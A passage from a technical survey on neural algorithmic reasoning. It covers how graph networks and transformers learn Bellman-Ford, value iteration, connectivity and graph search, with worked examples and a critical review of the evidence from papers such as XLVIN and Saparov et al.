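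Networks without such a penalty are much harder to interpret. Mohsenvand examined the real-valued network that scores 99.7% on Bellman-Ford, comparing the tests in each of its 128 channels with dozens of relations that a shortest-path algorithm might use. These included which of two nodes is closer to the source and which node comes before another on the best route so far. After eight loops, 71 channels were active. Every test matched one of the relations in 14 channels, one of the two tests matched in 15, and neither matched in 42. The unexplained channels may compute something sensible that was not on the list, but there is no evidence yet that this network runs Bellman-Ford.

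### What would show that a network runs a given algorithm

The most common evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm is that researchers can decode the algorithm's intermediate states from it. Yu and colleagues did this for FloydNet on the maximum-subarray task, where the states of successive layers followed the best subarray found so far. They caution that this does not establish that the network runs the reference algorithm. A network can hold a value without using it. Hint training makes this especially likely, because it rewards the network for reporting intermediate values even if a separate part computes the answer. Different algorithms can also produce the same intermediate values, particularly on small inputs.

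An intervention changes a stored value to test whether the network uses it. After round 2 of the four-node example, Bellman-Ford has stored 3 for node a and 5 for node c. If an experimenter changes a's value to 1, the next round must give c a distance of 1 + 1 = 2. A network that stores the distances without using them would still output 4. Bush and colleagues ran this kind of intervention on the Sokoban network. To show that a network runs a particular algorithm, experimenters would have to find that it responds as that algorithm does at every step and on inputs where rival algorithms would respond differently.

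Another test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. In the four-node graph, if the edge into b is lengthened by 1 and both edges out of b are shortened by 1, every route from s through b keeps its length, so the correct pointers stay the same. Mohsenvand applied such changes to the official test graphs. The cold networks, which use path lengths only to compare routes with the same two ends, gave the same answers every time. The real-valued network changed up to 636 of its 2,048 Bellman-Ford answers. The test was severe, because some of the changes brought many routes close to a tie and produced unusual edge weights, but it shows that a network with a nearly perfect score can depend on features of the input that don't affect the shortest path.

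The number of loops a network needs can also rule out algorithms. Mohsenvand ran trained networks on a map of 250 towns, the farthest 63 roads from the start. The cold network extended its routes by one road per loop and had every pointer right from loop 63, as Bellman-Ford would, although it could in principle have joined two long routes in one loop and finished in about six. The real-valued network never settled. After 71 loops, its three versions had 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 pointers right.

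The number of loops allowed during training can affect which procedure a network learns. Mohsenvand trained cold networks on 2-SAT, which asks whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of constraints on pairs of them. An unsolvable instance contains a contradiction, a chain of implications that leads from a variable to its negation and back. Allowing 9 to 12 loops at the largest training size let the network learn a rule that was good enough for small inputs but missed contradictions longer than about 24 to 31 implications. With only 7 or 8 loops and a lower learning rate, it learned to join chains, so each additional loop doubled the length of the contradictions it could detect. Across three seeds, these networks made one mistake in total on instances with 500 variables, where the contradictions were up to 511 implications long. Lowering the learning rate without reducing the loops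 gave only 68% accuracy at that size.

The strongest evidence comes from checking every step a network can take, which is possible if its state is discrete. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2025) built such a network. Each node is in one of a finite number of states, and attention selects a single message instead of averaging. This limits the number of possible transitions, so researchers can check them one by one. If every transition agrees with the algorithm, the network is correct on graphs of any size, because a larger graph only repeats the same transitions.

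However, this network needs hints. During training, it receives the true state at every step and runs for the true number of steps. Without hints, its breadth-first search labels only 79% of nodes correctly on graphs of 64 nodes, well below what most CLRS networks achieve. Discrete states, which make a procedure easy to verify, can also make it harder to learn from answers alone.

Mohsenvand trained checkable networks without hints on a narrower problem. A frozen language model reads statements about who is whose parent, and a small cold network learns from yes-or-no answers to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. The network stores three bits for each pair of names in the text, so its behaviour can be written as a finite table. Two checks on this table establish that the network never wrongly answers yes and that it can follow a chain of any length in the number of loops it has.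 Of 28 networks, including a few trained on a similar task about ages, 23 learned their task. Mohsenvand proved all 23 correct for texts of any length, provided that the language model reads the statements correctly and the relations contain no cycles.

The checks also showed that one of the five networks that failed to learn had found a slower procedure, which needs 2k loops for a chain of k statements. Testing could easily miss this difference. When the network could run until nothing changed, it was right on all 3,000 random texts. Within its normal number of loops, it was wrong on only four of them, although it could not follow a chain of even four statements in that many loops.

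These networks had no labels for intermediate steps, but their design built in much knowledge of the problem. Their bits could only switch on, as facts accumulate in a chain of reasoning, and their tests couldn't require a bit to be off. In preliminary runs with these restrictions, none of three networks learned the task. Mohsenvand then added a restriction that let the output accumulate evidence only for yes, and all three learned it.

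## Value iteration and planning with learned executors

The networks in the previous section received a complete problem, such as a graph or a list. An agent usually observes only its current situation, and has to learn where its actions lead and which outcomes bring rewards. Once it knows these things, value iteration can compute the best action. Value iteration is a dynamic program, so a GNN should suit it. Researchers have built agents around an executor, a GNN trained in advance to imitate the algorithm.

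### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the agent's problem as a set of states and a set of actions. Taking action a in state s gives a reward R(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). The reward and the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

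The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it always acts as well as possible. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state, commonly zero, and repeats the Bellman optimality update:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big)$$

For example, a robot can be in the hall, in the lab, or finished. In either room it can stop or move. Stopping finishes the task and gives a reward of 3 in the hall or 10 in the lab. Moving gives no reward. A move from the lab always leads to the hall, but a move from the hall reaches the lab with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. With γ = 0.9, the values change as follows.

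| Sweep | Hall | Lab | Finished | Best action in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 | Stop |
| 2 | 7.74 | 10 | 0 | Move |
| 3 | 8.59 | 10 | 0 | Move |

In sweep 1, every stored value is zero, so only the immediate rewards count. In sweep 2, moving from the hall is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3) = 7.74, which is more than the 3 for stopping. Sweep 3 repeats the calculation with the hall's new value and gives 8.59. Further sweeps approach 8.78. The robot already chooses the best action after two sweeps, although the hall's value is still about 1 too low.

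### The update as message passing

The value iteration update is message passing on a graph whose nodes are the states. Each edge carries a message from a possible next state back to the current one, and its type is the action that could cause that transition. The message is the next state's value times its probability and γ. The network sums the messages for each action, adds the action's reward, and takes the maximum over actions. If every action has one possible outcome, each sum has a single term, so only the maximum combines multiple messages. If γ is also 1 and the rewards are minus the edge weights, the update becomes Bellman-Ford's relaxation step with the signs reversed.

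In general, though, value iteration is harder to learn than Bellman-Ford. Because it uses expected values, it requires two aggregators in a fixed order, a sum and then a maximum. It also multiplies two inputs, the probability and the value. A product isn't linear, so a ReLU module may get it wrong outside its training range.

With discounting, the values usually approach the answer without reaching it. In the worst case, each sweep shrinks the error only by the factor γ, so reducing it to 1% of its initial size takes 44 sweeps for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99. As with PageRank, these numbers don't depend on the size of the graph. Discounting also limits the error that builds up from a learned update. If the update is wrong by at most ε in every sweep, then for γ = 0.9 the errors add up to at most ε + 0.9ε + 0.81ε + … = 10ε.

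The largest difference is that Bellman-Ford receives its edge weights as input, while an agent usually has to learn the rewards and transitions from experience.

In 2016, Tamar and colleagues built the value iteration update into a network for grid mazes, called the Value Iteration Network. A convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, collects the values of neighbouring squares, and a maximum chooses among the actions. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) notes that this design makes the transition probabilities the same everywhere on the grid. In *Generalized Value Iteration Networks* (2017), Niu, Chen and colleagues extended the idea to irregular graphs, including real street networks. *Towards Sample Efficient Agents through Algorithmic Alignment* (2020) applied Xu and colleagues' argument to value iteration.

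### Training a GNN to imitate value iteration

The planning networks of Tamar and Niu learned only from the task, so their planning modules could learn to compute something other than value iteration. *Graph neural induction of value iteration* (Deac, Bacon and Tang, 2020) instead trained a GNN on the correct values after every sweep. The GNN receives a separate graph for each action. Each node carries the state's current value and the reward for taking the action there, and each edge carries γ and the transition probability. The network passes messages within each graph, takes the maximum over the graphs, and converts the result into a new value for each state.

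The network was trained on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. At test time, it repeatedly took its own predictions as input until they converged. The table shows the share of states in which the predicted values led to the best action.

| Structure of the test MDP | 20 states, 5 actions | 50 states, 10 actions | 100 states, 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as in training | 97.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
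| Tree | 94.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Grid | 92.6% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Line | 88.1% | 88.4% | 89.3% |

The mean squared error of the values grew from 0.46 on the smallest random MDPs to 5.15 on the largest, but the choice of actions did not get worse. An agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, which the robot could do after two sweeps.

The high accuracy on random MDPs is weaker evidence than it appears. The test chooses an action by combining the network's values with the true rewards and probabilities, so a network that gave every state the same value would still choose the action with the largest immediate reward. In a dense random MDP, every action leads to a broad mixture of states, so the actions have similar expected future values and the immediate reward often determines which action is best. This may be why networks with a sum, an average or a maximum over next states all scored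 about 98% or 99%, although value iteration needs a weighted sum.

Mazes are a harder test because most moves have the same immediate reward, so the agent has to rely on the values. On mazes with about 20 states and 8 actions, accuracy fell to 69.9%. Deac, Bacon and Tang attribute the drop to training on dense graphs with random transitions, and suggest choosing training MDPs that resemble the intended environment.

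### The parts of XLVIN

An executor still needs a graph to run on. Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2020), in *XLVIN*, built an agent that constructs a small graph of imagined states around its current one. The name stands for "eXecuted Latent Value Iteration Network". The agent chooses each action in five stages:

1. An encoder z turns the observation s into a vector h = z(s). It can be a perceptron or, for images, a convolutional network.
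2. A transition model T predicts how an action changes this vector, so the imagined next state is h′ = h + T(h, a).
3. A fixed procedure applies every action to the current vector, then every action to each result, down to a depth of K. With 18 actions and K = 2, this gives 18 + 324 = 342 imagined states.
4. The executor passes messages over this tree for K rounds and returns an updated vector χ for the current state.
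5. A policy head reads both h and χ and gives a probability for each action.

The transition model learns from observed moves. For a move from s to s′ and an unrelated state s̃, training minimizes

$$d\big(z(s) + T(z(s),a),\ z(s')\big) + \max\big(0,\ \xi - d(z(\tilde{s}), z(s'))\big),$$

where d measures distance. The left-hand term pulls the prediction towards the true next state. The other term pushes the unrelated state at least ξ away from it. Without that term, the encoder could satisfy the loss by giving every state the same vector.

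Deac and colleagues first trained the executor on value iteration in artificial MDPs. They then trained the rest of the agent from rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly. They froze the executor's weights during this second stage because PPO could otherwise have changed them so much that the executor no longer computed anything like value iteration. They couldn't retrain the executor during this stage because that would require knowing the true MDP.

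Freezing the executor's weights doesn't ensure that the agent runs value iteration. In pretraining, the executor received values and rewards, but inside the agent it receives only vectors from the encoder and the transition model. The encoder and transition model have to learn to produce vectors that the frozen executor turns into something useful.

### Results with little data

Deac and colleagues compared XLVIN with a PPO agent that had no transition model or executor, and with ATreeC. ATreeC is an earlier agent that also expands a tree, but it predicts single numbers at the tree's nodes and combines them with a fixed formula. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and gets one point per step, up to 200. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-jointed arm and loses one point per step, up to 500. The agents had only 10 trajectories (recorded attempts) for CartPole and 100 for Acrobot.

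| Agent | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 104.6 | −500.0 |
| ATreeC | 117.1 | −500 |
| XLVIN, executor trained on random graphs | 199.2 | −353.1 |
| XLVIN, executor trained on CartPole-like trees | 195.2 | −245.4 |

In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, XLVIN reached the top but PPO and ATreeC never did. Deac and colleagues also tested three Atari games, Freeway, Alien and Enduro, with a million observed transitions. XLVIN stayed ahead of PPO, except that PPO caught up late in training on Enduro. The group's later paper, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021), extended the comparison to eight low-data settings and again found that XLVIN learned from less data than the baselines.

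On 8 × 8 mazes, XLVIN roughly matched the Value Iteration Network (VIN). It did worse on 16 × 16 mazes, but VIN had the advantage of being given the agent's location. When Deac and colleagues removed that information, VIN failed even on mazes whose goal was one step away.

XLVIN did all this with little look-ahead. An attempt at MountainCar can last 200 steps, but the agent looked only two steps ahead, and performance did not improve much beyond a depth of four in any environment. Two steps rarely reach the goal, so the vectors at the end of the tree must already contain information about which states are promising. Deac and colleagues found signs of this in the mazes, where the trained encoder mapped states near the goal to vectors close to the goal's own. Much of the long-range planning may therefore have taken place gradually in the encoder during training, rather than in the executor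 when the agent chose an action.

### The case for computing in vectors

A classical algorithm needs exact numbers as input. *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (Cappart, Chételat and colleagues, 2021) points out that producing them by hand from raw data is costly and error-prone, a problem researchers had already noticed in 1950s studies of railway networks. A neural network could learn to produce the numbers, but a wrong estimate can still ruin the plan. Suppose the robot's network estimates the lab's value as 3 instead of 10. Moving from the hall then appears to be worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 3) = 2.7, less than the 3 for stopping, so the robot stops even though the arithmetic in value iteration is correct.

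Researchers call this the scalar bottleneck, or algorithmic bottleneck. A vector can hold more than one estimate, as well as features of the state that don't fit into a single value, so an executor that works on vectors might lose less information. ATreeC's poor results are the main evidence for this in the XLVIN experiments. On Enduro, it did worse than PPO, which doesn't plan.

However, ATreeC and XLVIN differ in how they choose actions as well as in the width of the numbers. ATreeC's choice depends directly on the result of its tree calculation, whereas XLVIN's policy head also receives the original vector h, so it can learn to ignore the executor when the plan is bad. A fairer test would give ATreeC the same bypass.

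### Continuous actions

XLVIN tries every action, which is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as the force on a joint. *Continuous Neural Algorithmic Planners* (He, Veličković and colleagues, 2022) divides each quantity into a small number of levels. In a continuous version of MountainCar, with ten levels and 100 training episodes, the agent scored 63.4 with an executor trained on random graphs and 55.7 with one trained on graphs resembling the task, while PPO scored −5.0.

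Robots with several joints have too many possible combinations of actions to try them all. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has six action dimensions, so dividing each into 11 levels gives 11⁶ combinations, about 1.8 million. The agent sampled only ten of these at each imagined state. He, Veličković and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the sample. Drawing from a fixed bell curve centred on moderate actions and drawing from the agent's own current policy worked best. The agents scored higher than PPO on tasks with a swimming robot, a walking humanoid and HalfCheetah, and about the same as PPO on a task where the humanoid has to stand up.

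These gains are hard to attribute to value iteration. The Bellman update takes a maximum over all actions, and ten out of 1.8 million will almost never include the best one. Looking further ahead also didn't help in MountainCar. The agent's average score was 63.4 with one executor step, 34.5 with two and 43.6 with three, although the results varied so much between runs that these differences are uncertain. He, Veličković and colleagues suggest that more steps did worse because deeper graphs need more training data and the transition model's errors build up. PPO was the only baseline, and it lacked both the transition model and the executor, so the experiments can't show which of the two caused the improvement.

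### Removing only the executor

XLVIN's search is built in. Fixed code expands the tree, and the executor is trained beforehand to combine the results. The agent doesn't have to learn that comparing imagined futures is useful, unlike the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, which learned to plan without such parts. XLVIN's success would therefore show that a structural match helps, not that networks learn to plan unaided. Showing even that requires an experiment that removes only the executor. The ablations in the original XLVIN paper replaced the transition model with one that reconstructs images, and compared the executor with ATreeC's formula, but neither removed only the executor.

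Ong (2023), in *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, compared XLVIN with and without its executor on Acrobot, running each agent 20 times. Trained as in the original work, with one pass over each batch of experience, XLVIN did not reliably beat PPO in either of two implementations. With ten passes, it beat PPO in about 80% of comparisons between runs in Ong's implementation. But XLVIN with its executor beat XLVIN without it only 51% of the time, and an ordinary perceptron policy from a public software library beat the full XLVIN 73% of the time. The advantage over PPO on Acrobot probably came from XLVIN's additional layers. Ong did not test Atari games, where the executor may matter more.

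Ong used maps from the game Warcraft to study executors on a task that clearly needs an algorithm. A network takes an image of the terrain as input and outputs the shortest path from one corner to every square. Its first layers extract features for each square, and a module for Bellman-Ford then processes the grid. Ong trained the networks on 12 × 12 maps and tested them on 12 × 12 and 18 × 18 maps.

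Here the executor did help. A network with a frozen, pretrained executor beat both the same network without one and ResNet-18, a standard image network. A frozen GNN with random weights did worse than the pretrained executor despite performing the same amount of computation, so the added computation can't explain the whole gain.

Pretraining was unnecessary, though, if the GNN could learn from the task. Unfreezing the pretrained executor improved the results substantially. A GNN trained from random weights along with the rest of the network did about as well as the unfrozen executor on the basic task, and better on a variant where the network also had to choose between equally short paths by a fixed rule. The benefit came from a structure suited to Bellman-Ford rather than from pretraining on that algorithm. This supports algorithmic alignment more than it supports the use of frozen executors.

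The frozen executor also failed to beat the exact Bellman-Ford algorithm working on single numbers, so computing in vectors did not by itself remove the scalar bottleneck. Ong suspected that the limitation was having only one copy of the algorithm, and tested this by running many exact copies in parallel. The network learned separate edge weights and starting distances for each copy, and how to combine their outputs.

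On larger maps, the parallel copies beat every other module. On maps of the training size, they did about as well as the unfrozen executor on the basic task. Each training epoch took 11 seconds with the parallel copies and 51 seconds with the GNN that started from random weights. In *Parallelising Differentiable Algorithms Removes the Scalar Bottleneck*, Ong, Huszár and Veličković therefore propose calling the problem an "ensembling bottleneck".

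The parallel copies even did well on the variant with the fixed rule for ties, which Bellman-Ford alone cannot solve because it has no information about position. Ong found that some of the inputs the network had learned to give the copies were good estimates of the terrain costs, while others increased steadily across the map from side to side or from top to bottom. The network had apparently learned to use some of the copies to mark each square's position.

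## What transformers learn when trained on graph search

XLVIN and Ong's map networks each contained a module chosen to suit a planning algorithm. A standard transformer has no such module because it uses the same kind of layer for prose and graphs. This makes it a good test of what a generic architecture learns about search.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position can collect information from all the others. A search that follows one edge per layer can go only as many edges deep as there are layers. Merging known paths, as in path doubling, can cover much longer paths with the same number of layers. Algorithmic alignment therefore predicts that a transformer will learn to merge paths more easily than to explore them one at a time. But a transformer keeps one vector per token instead of a state for every pair of nodes, so a network of fixed width can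 carry out path doubling only up to some graph size.

### How many layers connectivity needs

Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) worked out how many layers a transformer needs for this problem by comparing it to a group of computers, each too small to hold the whole input. In every round, each computer works on its own part and then sends messages to the others. A transformer can carry out R such rounds with R + 1 layers, and the computers can imitate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. Known methods find the connected parts of a graph in about log D rounds, where D is the largest distance between two connected nodes. A transformer therefore needs only on the order of log D layers.

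A transformer of moderate width probably can't solve connectivity with far fewer than log N layers. This limit would follow from a well-known conjecture that parallel computers need about log N rounds to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of half the size. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends both results to a class of graph tasks that parallel computers handle well. GNNs that send messages only along the graph's edges do worse, because at a fixed width the depth they need in the worst case grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of edges.

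These results leave out constants, which can be large. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that d layers can handle any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. Forty layers are therefore enough for 1,024 nodes, and every two additional layers double the number of nodes. The construction also uses n³ blank tokens as working space, one for every ordered triple of the n nodes, or about a billion tokens for 1,024 nodes.

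Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found an exact limit for a simplified transformer that receives the table of a graph's edges. Each layer computes

$$\text{Attn}(h) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}\big(h W h^\top\big)\,h$$

and adds the result to its stored information. If h records which nodes each node can reach within r steps, the product of three copies of h covers 3r steps. L layers can therefore connect nodes up to 3ᴸ steps apart, which is nine steps for two layers and 27 for three. Ye and colleagues prove that no choice of non-negative weights does better on every graph. When they trained such networks, accuracy was at least 99% up to these distances, and predictions became unreliable beyond them.

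Sanford and colleagues also tested whether transformers learn a procedure of logarithmic depth when trained. In their k-hop task, the network starts from the last letter of a sequence, finds the previous occurrence of that letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this k times. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, and the b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c. In theory, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops. They trained networks on a mixture of all hop counts from 0 to 16. Networks with four layers learned up to 4 hops, those with five learned up to 8, and those with six learned up to 16. The attention patterns resembled the intermediate results of the theoretical construction. The short tasks in the mixture may have made the long ones easier to learn, but they didn't test this.

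### A transformer that learned to merge paths

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to do one step of a search. The input lists the edges of a directed graph without cycles, in random order, followed by a start node and a goal. The network must output the next node on a path to the goal. Training used only this answer, with no hints.

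They measured difficulty by the look-ahead, the number of steps that the network must search to choose correctly. This is usually the length of the path to the goal, but it is smaller if all the wrong branches end sooner, because the network can then rule them out. They generated training graphs in three ways:

- The naive distribution adds random edges between nodes. The look-ahead is typically one or two, and values above six almost never occur.
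- The star distribution has several chains of equal length leading away from the start, with the goal at the end of one.
- The balanced distribution makes all look-aheads equally common. It builds a path to the goal and wrong branches that are at least as long, then adds other nodes and edges so that simple cues, such as a node's number of neighbours, don't give away the answer.

After 883 million examples, a six-layer network trained on the balanced distribution was nearly perfect on all three kinds of test graphs. The network trained on naive graphs did poorly at a look-ahead of five, although its training data included some such cases. Saparov and colleagues repeated the experiment with each edge written as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training was similar.

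The balanced network learned to search without hints or a search module. Its training data helped, because the researchers had removed the shortcuts and made long searches common.

To find out which algorithm the network used, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed its computation one input at a time:

1. They changed each attention weight in the last layer and marked those that affected the network's answer.
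2. They worked back through the earlier layers, marking weights that affected either the answer or the weights already marked in the last layer.
3. For each marked weight, they replaced a node's name in the input with an unused one, or removed the information about a token's position. If the attention score changed, that part of the input had helped to determine it.
4. They linked the marked operations into chains leading from the input to the answer.

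In almost all examples, the chains followed a path-merging algorithm. Each node's vector holds a set of nodes that it can reach. In each layer, the node copies the set of some node already in its own set and merges the two. If s can reach b within two steps and b can reach c within two, one merge adds c to s's set, covering a path of up to four steps. This is path doubling, as the parallel structure of the transformer would suggest, except that it records whether a node can be reached instead of its distance. The same analysis did not find the algorithm in an untrained network.

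This evidence is stronger than evidence from decoding stored values because it comes from interventions. But the analysis left out any attention operation that was neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal. It therefore shows that an unbroken chain of merges led to the answer, but it does not rule out other contributions. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples.

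The merges were often smaller than they could have been. The network had more layers than it needed for its training graphs, so training didn't require it to double its reach with each merge. This probably explains why a network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

Transformers can also learn algorithms other than path merging. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that a small transformer trained to predict shortest paths on small undirected graphs learned to compare edges by coordinates derived from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes which edges meet across the whole graph. Its task differed from that of the path-merging transformer, which had to predict a single step towards a goal in a directed graph. The transformer's structure evidently narrows down the algorithm less than the path-merging result alone would suggest.

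### Larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues then trained eight-layer networks on graphs of different maximum sizes, using 14 random seeds for each size. The share of runs that learned the task within 236 million examples fell towards zero as the maximum size grew. Using a larger network did not help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a plateau sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it. A more modern way of encoding positions made no difference.

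The difficulty is in finding the right weights, not in a lack of layers. Eight layers of full merging would cover 256 steps, far more than any path in a 31-node graph. Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve search with standard training, a claim that goes well beyond their experiments on small models. They also leave open the possibility that much larger models, or a curriculum that starts with easy examples, might succeed.

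Later work confirms how much the training data matter. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers to predict which nodes are connected in random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks got nearly every new random graph entirely right, but failed on almost every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes, even though the longest distance in such a chain is nine, the most two layers can cover. They also failed on graphs made of two separate groups, with each node linked directly to every other node in its group.

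The cause was a shortcut: in random graphs, two nodes with many edges are usually connected. For the simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues show that if a layer treats all nodes alike, its weights split into two parts,

$$W = A \otimes I + B \otimes J,$$

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. The first part combines information only between nodes that share neighbours, and it carries out the path-merging computation. The second part adds up information over the whole graph, which amounts to counting edges. Disconnected graphs penalize the second part, because it connects nodes that have no path between them. Connected nodes more than 3ᴸ steps apart strengthen it, because the first part can't link them and the shortcut can.

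Ye and colleagues therefore removed every training graph with a distance greater than nine. The ordinary transformers then generalized to the chains and the fully connected groups. A one-layer network can cover three steps, but it did not learn to when its training graphs were too easy, with distances of at most two. So adding layers is not enough, because the training data must also include distances close to the network's limit.

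Part of this explanation has been proved for the simplified transformer with non-negative weights. The shortcut disappears wherever training converges if the penalty from disconnected graphs outweighs the reward from connected ones. The result for ordinary transformers has been observed but not proved.

None of this resolves the failure on larger graphs, because Saparov and colleagues used graphs that the network could already handle. Ye and colleagues also set an easier task. Their networks received each node's connections as a row of a table instead of a shuffled list of edges, and the training labels covered every pair of nodes, including close ones.

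### Writing out the steps

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps runs once for each token, and each run can read everything written so far. The text stores the state of the search, so the network only has to compute the next step. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the whole transformer becomes one module that the algorithm applies repeatedly, much like the processor of a CLRS network. A long sequential search can then be a good match for the transformer, even though it is a poor match for the layers within a single run.

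In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in which a transformer receives the edges of two separate chains and a starting node, and must find the end of the chain that contains that node. They prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for every chain length if it has to answer immediately. They also prove that a single layer is enough if the transformer can write down one node at a time.

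The drawback is that the model may need to write many steps. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer of moderate width must write at least k tokens to make k hops, whereas a deeper network needs only about log k layers and no written steps.

Each written token also represents only one node, which suits depth-first search better than a search that follows many paths at once. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that feed their output vector back in without first turning it into a token, so that one vector can represent many nodes. They prove that a two-layer transformer can decide which nodes are reachable in D of these continuous steps, where D is the longest distance in the graph. The best known method with ordinary tokens takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes, though nobody has shown that so many are necessary. In their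 experiments, a two-layer network with continuous steps did better than a 12-layer network that wrote tokens. The two-layer network's vectors came to represent several possible paths at once, although it was trained only on the best path for each graph.

Having the network write out its search steps did not remove the difficulty that Saparov and colleagues had found. The researchers trained three-layer networks to predict the next node in a depth-first search, given the graph and the nodes visited so far. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs still took much more training. Bigger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took more computation, so they saved none overall.

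### Depth-first search from worked traces

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) ask how large a transformer must be to take one step of a depth-first search. They measure a layer's size as the product of its number of attention heads, the length of its vectors and the bits of precision per number. This product limits how much information the layer can deliver to one position. On dense graphs of N nodes, a single layer needs a size of order N², while two layers need only order N log N. For 1,000 nodes, that is about 1,000,000 versus 10,000, ignoring constants. The difference does not apply to running time or parameter count.

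A single layer has trouble because the prompt lists each edge as two tokens, one for each end. The token for an edge's far end doesn't include the near end, so the layer can't match the far end to the current node and has to pass on information about all the edges at once. In a two-layer model, the first layer adds to each token a copy of the one before it. Each edge is then contained in a single token, and each token in the written trace shows which move led to it.

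The second layer has two heads. The forward head gives a score to each child of the current node and cancels the scores of those already visited. The backtracking head adds a smaller score to each node from which the search entered the current node and subtracts the same amount from each node it went to next. If the search went to a node and came back, the two amounts cancel, so only the node to return to keeps a backtracking score. The table follows a search from s to b in the four-node graph of the first section, with a forward score of 2 and a backtracking score of 1.

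| Trace so far | Forward scores | Backtracking score | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | a: 2, b: 2 | none | a (tie) |
| s, a | c: 2 | s: 1 | c |
| s, a, c | none | a: 1 | a |
| s, a, c, a | none | s: 1 | s |
| s, a, c, a, s | b: 2 | none | b |

The search goes back only when it has no unvisited child, because the forward score is larger.

Further layers provide the look-ahead of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps mentioned in the first section (5 for k = 5, 17 for k = 7). Before each move, the network tests whether a child leads to the goal within that range. Of the k layers, k − 3 each double the range by merging paths, so the network searches in parallel within each written step and sequentially from one step to the next. The test shows whether the goal is within range, but not which route is shortest. It also doesn't guarantee a much faster search in the worst case, when the goal may be out of range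 for most of the search.

These are proofs that suitable weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, learns the two-layer solution. The training data use a single graph, and training averages over every way of renaming its nodes. In this graph, a short path leads to a node with several dead-end children, and the correct trace visits each child in turn and comes back. The trained network can then take correct steps on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations, drawn from 300 random graphs.

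The traces help substantially because they label every move, including every return from a dead end, so they are hints in the sense used for CLRS. Ma and Sojoudi also fixed the first layer and the outputs of both heads, so training determined only which tokens the heads attend to. The starting weights matter too. If they are all exactly equal, the backtracking head never becomes active under one common convention for the slope of ReLU at zero. The proof also doesn't cover larger graphs, because the size of the weight matrices depends on the number of nodes.

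### Learning from the outcome

Reinforcement learning doesn't need such traces, because it rewards the network only for reaching the correct result. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained this way on the two-chain task learns to follow the chain node by node, even though walking back and forth until it happened to reach the correct end would earn the same reward.

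The proof requires that a fixed share of the training examples start near the end of a chain. If every example starts far from the end, learning takes exponentially long. The network also has to start with a slight bias toward forward moves, as a pretrained model might. It has to follow the right edges, but it never has to choose between branches or recover from a dead end.

Experiments with a language model show the same need for easy examples. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations, rewarding it for correct final answers in the required format. On problems of difficulty 15, it reached 52.9% accuracy after training on that difficulty alone and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. A mixture from 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%, but training only on very easy problems did not work.

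*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn a search task that requires backtracking. An agent explores a hidden tree in which every inner node has k children. At each step it observes which node it is at and whether that node is an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It receives a reward only at the goal. The transformer has two heads, one for the actions already tried at the current node and one for signs of a dead end.

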